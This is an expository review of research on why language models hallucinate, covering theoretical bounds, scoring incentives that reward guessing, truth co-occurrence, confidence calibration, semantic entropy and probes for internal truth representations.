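Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of this result, without prompts or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They distinguish predicting text from generating it. One of their examples is a sentence about a named woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard is right to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but if a model made up sentences of this kind, nearly all would be false. Despite their title, they say hallucination isn't inevitable, because post-training can reduce it while making the model somewhat less calibrated.

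Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the hallucination rate changes with the singleton rate, the share of training facts that appear only once. They used very simple models that choose each item in a list based on the one before it, and trained them on 10,000 facts about films, each consisting of an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate can stay below the singleton rate because the lower bound on hallucination subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

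Miao and Kearns then made calibration worse on purpose by repeating some of the training examples, sometimes as few as 5%. This cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight set-ups with larger, fine-tuned models. This is good evidence for the theory because they changed only how often the model saw certain true statements and added no information about which statements were false.

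Giving up calibration may not prevent hallucination, though. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define "innovation" as any probability a model puts on statements outside its training data. They prove that, under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More data doesn't prevent this as long as the model still innovates.

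This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. The assumption rules out generalisation. A model that had learned to add would be innovating when it gave the sum of two numbers it had never seen together, but its answer would be right. Kalai and Vempala exclude such cases, and say there is no statistical reason for a model to get "572 < 120523" wrong.

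Many facts fall between arbitrary ones like birthdays and regular ones like sums. A person's name, for example, is some evidence of where they were born. If such patterns let the memorising model get half of the unseen answers right, its error rate would fall from 20% to about 10%. Other departures from the assumptions raise the error rate. Real training text contains errors, and users may ask about obscure people more often than the training text discusses them.

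The theorem also can't explain made-up academic references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Most publications appear in many places, such as CVs, indexes and other papers' bibliographies, so their singleton rate should be low. Both papers suggest that the fault may lie in how a network stores such titles. If that is right, the malfunction reading explains invented references better than it explains invented birthdays.

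### Guessing under accuracy scoring

Post-training could in principle teach the memorising model to abstain whenever it has no stored answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, so even a random guess is the better strategy, as in OpenAI's birthday example. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a model with probability q of being right scores q points on average by answering and none by abstaining.

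A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score from answering is

q − L(1 − q)

which is positive only if q is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of one point, a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of three points the threshold is 75%, and with nine it is 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, and in a test on four models this "open rubric" stopped accuracy scores from counting against a method that reduced hallucination.

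They also reviewed ten influential evaluations and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, a reply that doesn't help the user may get 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair reply containing hallucinations may get 5 or 6.

The mathematics is trivial, and the argument depends on how much these scores influence training. A leaderboard affects a model's weights only if developers use similar scores as rewards, or choose data and methods by how well the resulting models score. Developers can also choose not to optimize for these scores, as OpenAI seems to have done with gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on about half of SimpleQA.

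Accuracy scoring also rewards true answers, so the resulting guesses aren't entirely indifferent to truth. The best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be correct, which requires using whatever relevant information the model has. But accuracy scoring doesn't reward showing the user that this information was limited.

### Imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* uses the term "imitative falsehoods" for errors a model makes by matching its training text, such as the common misconceptions GPT-3 repeats. If 30% of the passages that answer a question give the popular wrong answer, the training penalty is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 30%, and more data of the same kind won't change this.

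In 2021, larger versions of GPT-3 gave fewer true answers to TruthfulQA's questions than smaller ones, and the GPT-Neo/J models showed a similar pattern. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which models get worse as they grow, classifies this as "unwanted imitation". Odd phrasing probably doesn't explain the trend, because the models also did poorly on paraphrases of the questions and didn't show the same weakness on similarly worded control questions. The trend is of historical interest now, but it is what we would expect if the errors came from models succeeding at their training objective.

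Lopez-Paz (2026) argues in *Against All Likelihood* that likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. Unlikely things happen every day, such as somebody winning the lottery, and a lie becomes likely if enough people repeat it. Lopez-Paz concludes that treating likelihood as the main proxy for truth is a "category error", and proposes judging a statement by whether it holds up across changes of setting and perspective.

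This is right about the probability of a single statement. But a model trained on likelihood could still use information about truth, because whether one statement is true may help predict the next.

### The persona hypothesis

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that learning to predict text could teach a model to recognise reliable sources. A source that is right about vaccines is probably also right about history, and reliable sources may share other features, such as a formal style. They call this cluster of features a truthful persona. A model that recognises the persona from a few sentences can better predict what the source will write on other topics.

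They tested this in an invented world of arithmetic. Each operator had two interpretations, and the researchers picked one at random to count as true. For example, applying an operator to 3 and 2 might give 5 under one interpretation and 1 under the other. Four sources then wrote equations. In one version, two sources used the true interpretation of every operator at least 80% of the time, and the other two used it at most 20% of the time. In a second version, each source was truthful about different operators, so there was no generally truthful group.

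Joshi and colleagues trained small language models on these equations, then trained probes to predict whether a model's next answer would be true. The probes worked better when the data included a truthful group. But since the researchers chose the "true" interpretations at random, they could have swapped the labels without changing the structure of the text. The models learned that there were two groups, but they could not have learned from the equations which group was right.

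In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca, a language model tuned to follow instructions, on true answers to some of TruthfulQA's questions. Human raters then judged 58% of its answers to the remaining questions truthful, up from 32%. Training on false answers lowered the figure to 7%. The two sets of questions had no facts in common, so they infer that the training had switched Alpaca toward a general persona it already represented.

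A simpler explanation for part of the gain, which Joshi and colleagues point out, is that many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption and the right answer is often just "no". On a separate set of common misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful training lowered it to 31%. The evidence that training carries over to new questions is therefore clearer for untruthfulness than for truthfulness.

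### The truth co-occurrence hypothesis

A persona might be only a writing style. Ravfogel and colleagues remove style and assume only that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis.

In the toy setting, every text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. One text might pair the capital of France with "Paris" and Churchill's nationality with "British". With probability ρ the text is true, meaning that both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random.

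Suppose a model has memorised all the correct attributes and has to predict the last token. If it can tell that the text is true, it can predict the token with certainty and pays no penalty. If it can tell that the text is false, it spreads its probability evenly over all the attributes. A model that can't tell has to hedge, putting a probability of about ρ on the correct attribute and dividing the remainder among the others. When there are very many attributes, hedging costs an extra −log ρ on each true text and an extra −log(1 − ρ) on each false one. The average extra cost is

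H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

This is the binary entropy of ρ, the amount the model saves per text, on average, by inferring whether the text is true. With logarithms to base 2, the saving is one bit if half the texts are true, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are true, as in the main experiments. Most of that 0.08 comes from the rare false texts, on each of which a hedging model's loss is more than six bits higher.

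The model can infer from the first pair whether the text is true. If the text gives "Rome" as the capital of France and the model has stored "Paris", the mismatch shows that the text is false and that the second attribute will be random.

Training went through two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches of examples, the model memorised the correct attributes. It then predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even in false texts, so its loss on those texts was high. At around 7,500 batches, after roughly a million examples, a truth direction appeared quite suddenly. A probe could now separate true from false texts, and at about the same time the model began giving the correct attribute a lower probability in false texts.

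Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how their simplest model does this. It averages the vectors for the first subject and attribute, which largely cancel out if the attribute is correct. A later step rescales the result to a standard length. After a true pair, less is left over than after a false one, so the rescaling magnifies the prediction for the second attribute more and makes it sharper.

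"Truth" in this world means the attribute the training data most often gives for a subject. If most texts gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, the model would store "Sydney", and "Canberra" would count as false.

### Do falsehoods really cluster?

The toy world has co-occurrence built in, so the argument needs evidence that ordinary text has it too. Ravfogel and colleagues examined 2,913 documents, which they describe as news articles. Annotators had labelled each event in them by whether it happened. Of the labels that expressed certainty, 2.09% were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, the probability that two events from the same article were both certain-false would be 0.00044. The observed rate was 0.0009, about twice as high.

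*MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) labels an event certain-false if the text indicates that it didn't happen. Annotators judged this from the text alone, so the label doesn't mark false statements. In "The company did not sign the contract", the signing is certain-false, though the sentence may well be true. An article full of confident lies could have no certain-false events. The figures show that events reported as not having happened cluster together, but they are weak evidence about whether false claims do.

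Even if the labels meant what the argument requires, the effect would be small. At these rates, one label carries about 0.0003 bits of information about another in the same article, compared with about 0.15 bits if the labels within an article always matched. A weak signal could still add up over the many statements in a long document. It is still plausible that falsehoods cluster, for example on conspiracy sites, but these numbers don't establish it.

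There is better evidence that a real model behaves as the hypothesis predicts. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Meta's language model Llama-3-8B statements about which languages people speak. The probability of the correct answer to the next statement was about 4.5 times lower after two false statements than after true ones. But the model may simply have been continuing a pattern of wrong answers in the prompt.

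### Truth or predictability

In the toy world, false attributes are random, whereas many real falsehoods belong to a consistent system. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested how much this matters by training small models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Both were equally common, so a model that merely copied frequencies would give the correct one a probability of one half.

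The result depends on how this preference is measured. If a model gives half the probability to the correct solution and divides the other half among ten errors, the correct solution easily beats any single error, even though the model has no preference for correctness. So Krestnikov compared the correct solution with all the errors added together. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the total, a real but modest preference. Compared with one error at a time, the correct solution would have won 87% of the time.

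When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the preference disappeared. The correct solution got 49%, and the result was much the same in models with up to three billion parameters. The models also showed no preference for original Wikipedia paragraphs over versions that replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". The one exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution, which lost some probability to the correct version. Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

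These models are small, and most of the experiments concern mathematics. Still, the results suggest that next-token prediction favours truth over falsehood only to the extent that the falsehood is harder to predict. A popular myth that people repeat in the same form is about as easy to predict as a fact.

Large models don't settle on one side of this distinction during pretraining either. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OLMo3 that its developers had released from many stages of training. The prompt gave the model obviously true and obviously false claims with correct labels, then asked it to judge misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that had learned to label what sounds true would fit the examples but misjudge the test claims.

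Performance jumped up and down between saved versions of the model during training, while scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. In one extreme case, the 32-billion-parameter model's score on an arithmetic task in the same set of tests went from 81% to 0% and back to 82% within about 40 billion tokens of training. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and superficial mechanisms compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data may decide which one wins. In the toy world, by contrast, the truth direction persisted once it had appeared.

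### What the two results imply together

The memorising model from the singleton theorem has an almost ideal internal signal of which answers to trust. If it has stored a birthday, it puts all its answering probability on one date, and if it hasn't, it spreads that probability evenly over 365. It still makes up dates for people whose birthdays it hasn't stored, because matching the training text means stating dates as often as people do, not because it fails to separate what it has learned from what it hasn't.

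In the toy world, the model similarly infers that a text is false and then makes the correct answer less likely. This is a success under the pretraining objective, since the next attribute in a false text will probably be wrong. Tracking truth more accurately therefore makes the model better at continuing false texts with more falsehoods.

So a model can track truth, as it can track the Othello board, even though the objective leaves it out. But finding a truth-tracking mechanism in a pretrained model wouldn't be enough to show that falsehoods are malfunctions, because the mechanism would also have to work toward true answers. In a finished chatbot, that depends on whether post-training connects the signal to what the chatbot says, and neither result covers that kind of post-training.

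The mechanism in the toy world is also limited because it works by comparing a statement with a stored fact. For a person whose birthday never appeared in training, the model has no stored fact to compare and can have at most a flat spread of probabilities. For a popular myth, the stored "fact" may be the myth itself, so the comparison would mark the myth as true and its correction as false. If large models work similarly, a probe for truth should do well on widely reported facts, detect little on obscure ones, and give confidently wrong results on myths that most of the training text repeats.

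## Does a model's confidence track whether it is right?

The memorising model's probabilities concentrate on one date only for birthdays it has stored, so anyone who could see them would know which of its answers to trust. Real models are less clear-cut, and researchers have tried several ways of getting a similar signal from them.

### Ways to measure confidence

On a multiple-choice question, the simplest measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gives to the token "A", "B", "C" or "D". Confidence is harder to measure on open questions because the probability is split among different wordings of the same answer. For example, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" may be the same answer.

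One way around this is to ask the model whether an answer it has already given is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question and its own proposed answer, followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". They used P(True) to mean the probability the model assigned to "(A)".

They also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. To make the training data, they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the question went into the data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". An extra output on the network learned to predict these labels.

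Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The model generates that number as text, so it doesn't have to match the probabilities that produced the answer. Or they can ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. If seven answers out of ten name the same city, they put the model's confidence in that city at 70%.

### Calibration and discrimination

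The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

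| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 95% | 40 | 80% | 15 points |
| Middle | 30 | 70% | 21 | 70% | 0 points |
| Low | 20 | 40% | 10 | 50% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.095, or 9.5 percentage points. The model's average confidence is 76.5% and its overall accuracy is 71%, a difference of 5.5 points. The ECE is larger because underconfidence in one bin doesn't cancel overconfidence in another.

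If this model gave every answer a confidence of 71%, its ECE would fall to zero, but its confidence would be useless for finding errors. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, make the same point about a model that is 60% confident in everything and right 60% of the time. They call the missing property discrimination. Researchers usually measure it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model in the table has an AUROC of about 0.64 if answers in the same bin count as tied. A constant confidence of 71% would lower that to 0.5, the same as chance.

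Discrimination matters more than calibration for deciding between the two readings. If a model has machinery that tracks truth, it should be more confident in its true answers than in its false ones, but a model can be well calibrated without that difference.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

Early results were poor. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested whether the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were well calibrated on question answering. Their answer was "a relatively emphatic no".

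Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues got much better results from Anthropic's models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. When the prompt listed the options by letter, the large models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests, including TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions. But accuracy and calibration both got worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". This suggests the models were better at comparing options than at judging whether any of them was true.

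The models were worse at judging their own answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability a model gave that its answer was correct, was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. It improved when the prompt included examples and, on short-answer tasks, when the model was shown five of its own sampled answers before judging one of them. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them, perhaps because a model is likely to rate its own mistakes as plausible.

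P(IK) carried over only partly to new subjects. After training on trivia alone, the largest model had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a story-completion test. Adding LAMBADA, arithmetic and programming to the training raised the AUROC on LAMBADA to 0.853, and from 0.624 to 0.752 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems left out of both rounds of training.

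These scores might show only that the model can tell which questions are hard for anyone. So Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with similar abilities but different pretraining data, and found that each predicted its own successes slightly better than the other's. This is the study's best evidence that a model has information about its own knowledge.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that post-training made the model's calibration worse. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4's ECE, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.7 percentage points after pretraining to 7.4 after post-training. Its answers did not get worse, since the two versions did equally well on multiple-choice questions across the exams OpenAI tried.

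The same post-training greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, which seems to count against the view that training on human approval doesn't make models more truthful. But OpenAI didn't check whether the post-training data contained TruthfulQA's questions, so the improvement may not reflect a general gain in truthfulness.

The distortion may have been mostly exaggeration. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with RLHF looked badly calibrated on three tests, but that raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this. Temperature divides the logarithms of the model's probabilities before software turns them back into probabilities, so raising it makes them more even. On a question with two options, a confidence of 99% becomes about 86%. Raising the temperature never changes which option is ahead, so it could fix the calibration only if RLHF had exaggerated the model's confidence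 without erasing the information in it.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reports that the confidence percentages GPT-4 and ChatGPT stated when asked were substantially better calibrated than their token probabilities, even after a temperature adjustment.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to one question vary in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it in three steps:

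1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Have a language model check pairs of answers, and put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together, while "Rome" gets its own cluster.
3. Compute the entropy of the clusters, −Σ p_c log p_c, where p_c is the share of the probability in cluster c. If only the text of the answers is available, the share of the ten answers serves as an approximation.

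Semantic entropy is zero if all ten answers mean the same thing. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. If the ten answers split six to four between these variants, the semantic entropy would be 0.97 bits.

"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tested a method that samples several answers to a question, groups them by meaning, and measures how much the meanings vary. The test covered 30 combinations of models and question sets, with models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, scored 0.698, and ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a different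 answer, scored 0.691. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations scored 0.687, and it did worse on kinds of question that were missing from its training data. Semantic entropy needs no such training, but it can group answers wrongly. When a model gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method counted these as different answers and flagged a correct answer as a likely error.

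Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for an answer that is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another sample might well have been different. Their results suggest that many of these models' errors were confabulations. This counts against Hicks, Humphries and Slater's argument that the same process produces truths and falsehoods. The sampling procedure was the same for both, but the distributions it sampled from were often measurably different.

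The indifference reading can accommodate this, though, because some questions have a common answer in the training text and others don't.

### Why pretrained models are calibrated over meanings

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why agreement between samples should be calibrated in a pretrained model. Suppose that whenever 70% of a model's samples share a meaning, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The model could reduce its training penalty by moving some probability away from the most common meaning in all such cases. If this adjustment is easy to learn, pretraining should already have made it.

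The argument resembles the proof that pretraining makes distributional calibration error small, but this argument covers every level of confidence. Distributional calibration concerns a single threshold, so it is a weaker property than a low expected calibration error (ECE), as OpenAI notes.

To make the adjustment, a model must be able to predict before it starts writing which meanings its answers will have, though it doesn't need to predict which meaning is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expected good calibration from pretrained models that answer directly, but not necessarily from post-trained models or from models that work through a problem first.

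The study included more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, usually with 50 samples per question. Pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly all well calibrated, while post-trained models were often overconfident. When pretrained models wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but appeared in only a modest share of the samples.

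They also compared three versions of a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. The pretrained version and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a third version, which was fine-tuned and then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model to favour one answer over another. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes the same pattern in a small Qwen model. Its DPO training on trivia paired each correct answer with an empty string, so the model learned to prefer answering over giving no answer, but no pair included a wrong answer to avoid.

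Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as far larger ones, even though they get many more questions wrong. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence of how much a model knows.

### Stated confidence in current models

The confidence a model expresses in words is the kind that matters to most chatbot users. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) compares models that reason in writing before they answer with similar models that don't. The reasoning models were better calibrated, even when the other models got a comparable two-step prompt. But some reasoning models rarely considered their own confidence until the researchers forced them to.

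*ConfidenceBench* (2026) rates models by their Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with little reasoning, 0.117 at its standard setting and 0.121 with more reasoning. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than models from the previous generation. *ConfidenceBench* concludes that larger models are better calibrated, but the Brier score also rewards accuracy, so part of their advantage may come from answering more questions correctly.

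Newer models also seem to make judgements that agree better with their stated confidence. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found this when GPT, Claude and Gemini models judged texts for faithfulness to a source. This agreement doesn't show that the judgements are correct.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several companies' models a chart-reading quiz. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged 97.9 out of 100, close to its accuracy of 97.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence averaged 97.8, but its accuracy was 84.3%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6 Sol, but its confidence averaged only 89.3. GPT-5.6 Sol's result is weak evidence of good calibration because the quiz was easy, and an average confidence near 98 will match the accuracy of any model that gets nearly everything right.

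Sánchez also tested models on 41 questions about a collection of financial documents. When the collection included irrelevant files, accuracy on the questions that needed five linked look-ups ranged from 38% to 71%. Sánchez reports that stated confidence was the same for right and wrong answers. Both tests are small, and some of Sánchez's conclusions from the document test depend on how strict the grading is.

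Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) ran a much harder test in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, they asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. After an audit, 87 conjectures remained. The model's average forecast for these was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%), giving an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.513.

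The model's forecasts still ranked the problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled two of the 42 conjectures to which it gave a probability between 50% and 59%, and three of the eight between 80% and 89%. This ranking is uncertain because there were only nine successes, some of which shared a method. The overconfidence is clear, but the design probably exaggerated it, because a list of problems that a model expects to solve will include many whose difficulty it has underestimated.

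Stated confidence may also depend on things unrelated to truth. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that instruction-tuned models are more confident in the same answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when it comes from the user.

### Errors that repeated sampling misses

Sampling finds errors only if the answers vary. Suppose 90% of the relevant training passages repeat a myth, and a model repeats it in the same proportion. If we sample ten answers, all ten will repeat the myth about 35% of the time. If the proportion is 99%, this happens about 90% of the time. Whenever all ten answers agree, the semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be for a well-known fact. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method doesn't help with consistent errors, such as misconceptions a model learned from its training data.

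In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness on 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA questions about misconceptions, P(True) and semantic entropy were far worse at separating right from wrong answers than classifiers trained on the models' internal activations. On ordinary questions, the methods did about equally well. As the indifference reading predicts, the confidence visible in a model's output seems to follow how common an answer is in text, rather than whether it is true, when the two differ.

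The good calibration that Kadavath and colleagues found on TruthfulQA is consistent with this, because their models could see the correct answer among the options. A model can also be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing a myth from a fact, if it gives each 50% and is right half the time.

Even on ordinary factual questions, a model's confidence is a far from perfect guide to whether it is right. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results and found that most AUROC scores fell between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its errors to 5% by withholding uncertain answers would also mean withholding 52% of its correct answers. That share would be about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and would fall below 5% only at 0.95 or above.

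They conjecture that models may lack the information to separate truths from errors perfectly. This must be right for birthdays that never appeared in training. But the scores they reviewed come largely from measures of uncertainty in the output, and Cho and colleagues' results suggest that such measures can miss information inside the network.

### Uncertainty that users don't see

AUROC scores well above 0.5 are hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing inside a model separates knowing from guessing. But they don't show that the model is concerned with truth, or even that its confidence tracks truth. Someone who knew only how often people in a town repeat each rumour could also make well-calibrated guesses about which rumours were true, as long as the most common ones usually were. Showing that a model's confidence tracks truth itself would require comparing its confidence in facts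 with its confidence in equally common myths.

The way models express uncertainty in ordinary use gives stronger support to the indifference reading. The chatbots asked about "PGGB" expressed no doubt, though repeated sampling might have revealed some. Yona and colleagues argue that a model that expresses confidence should at least be one that would probably give the same answer again, and they judge that current models meet this standard poorly. A model could meet it without being able to recognise all its errors, since the standard concerns only the model's own uncertainty. If a model's wording is equally firm whether its samples agree or vary widely, its output is indifferent to that uncertainty.

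A defender of the malfunction reading can argue that the fault lies in how the model's confidence signal is put into words, which developers could repair. The same argument applies to the example in *The Polite Liar* of a model that never qualifies its answers. Training that rewards accurate confidence may help, although *CALIBER* (2026) warns that a method that improves only calibration or only discrimination can make the other worse. Even a complete repair would fix only errors the model is uncertain about, so it would not stop a chatbot from confidently repeating common myths.

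## Do models represent truth internally?

Cho and colleagues' results on popular myths suggest that a model may distinguish truths from falsehoods internally even when its output doesn't show it.

That suggestion combines three claims. The weakest is that truth is decodable, meaning that a researcher can tell from the model's activations whether a statement is true. A stronger claim is that the model represents truth in a general form, with the same internal feature marking true statements about cities, chemistry and arithmetic. The strongest is that the model uses this feature to produce its answers. The malfunction reading depends on this last claim, while decodability alone is compatible with the indifference reading.

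### How a probe works

A language model passes text through a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token. In Llama-3.3-70B, one of Meta's models, each vector contains 8,192 numbers.

To make a probe, researchers run the model on statements they know to be true or false and record a vector for each, often at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole statement. They then fit a small classifier that predicts the label from the vector. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results:

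p(x) = σ(θ · x + b)

Here x is the activation vector, θ is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. The weights define a direction in activation space, which is a truth direction if true statements lie further along it than false ones.

Researchers often choose θ by logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until they fit the labels as well as possible. A difference-of-means probe needs no such fitting. It takes the average vector of the true statements and subtracts the average vector of the false ones:

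θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with true statements averaging (2, 1) and false ones (−2, −1). Then θ would be (4, 2). If b is zero, a new statement with the vector (1, 0) would score 4, which σ converts into a 98% probability of being true.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) argues that logistic regression can miss the direction along which truth varies. If the vectors vary with another feature, such as topic, and the two directions overlap, logistic regression tilts its weights to reduce the interference. The tilted probe may classify the training statements better, but the difference between the mean vectors for true and false statements is a better guess at what the model represents.

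### Early evidence that truth is decodable

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, reported an early positive result. They used a non-linear classifier with three hidden layers on two models of about seven billion parameters. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) explains that they trained it on statements about five topics and tested it on a topic they had left out, so it couldn't rely on the peculiarities of one subject. They concluded that activations can reveal whether a statement is true, whether the model was given the statement or generated it. Their title overstates this result, because a classifier that separates truths from falsehoods doesn't show that the model is lying.

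Marks and Tegmark used simpler statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", so that any failure was unlikely to come from the model's ignorance. They trained probes on number comparisons and tested them on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. With the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, the probes classified more than 95% of the Spanish statements correctly. Probes generally transferred better in the larger models.

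They also checked whether the probes were just detecting how likely the text was. Negation is useful for this because it often makes the likely continuation false. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B rates "France" as the most probable country. Truth and log probability had a correlation of 0.85 among plain statements about cities, but −0.63 among negated ones. A probe trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on sets of statements where the correlation was negative. The truth probes did better, so they must have been detecting something other than plausibility.

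This counts against the simplest form of the indifference reading, on which a model represents only how likely its text is. But Marks and Tegmark accept that they can't distinguish truth from common belief, because all their statements were uncontroversial.

### Looking for truth without labels

A probe trained on human labels may learn what people think is true, which is a problem on questions that people get wrong. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no labels and relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

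1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record an activation vector for each statement. Subtract the average "Yes" vector from all the "Yes" vectors and the average "No" vector from all the "No" vectors, since otherwise the most obvious difference within each pair would be its last word.
3. Use a linear probe to assign each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".
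4. Adjust the probe's weights to minimise the following loss, averaged over all the questions:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the right-hand term penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. For example, if p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

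The loss is symmetric in p⁺ and p⁻, so it can't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues evaluated CCS using whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. Averaged across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for bias toward one option, and logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%.

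Burns and colleagues then put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This didn't mislead most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS applied to the same model's activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. In this model, at least, the activations still contained information about the right answer when the output got worse.

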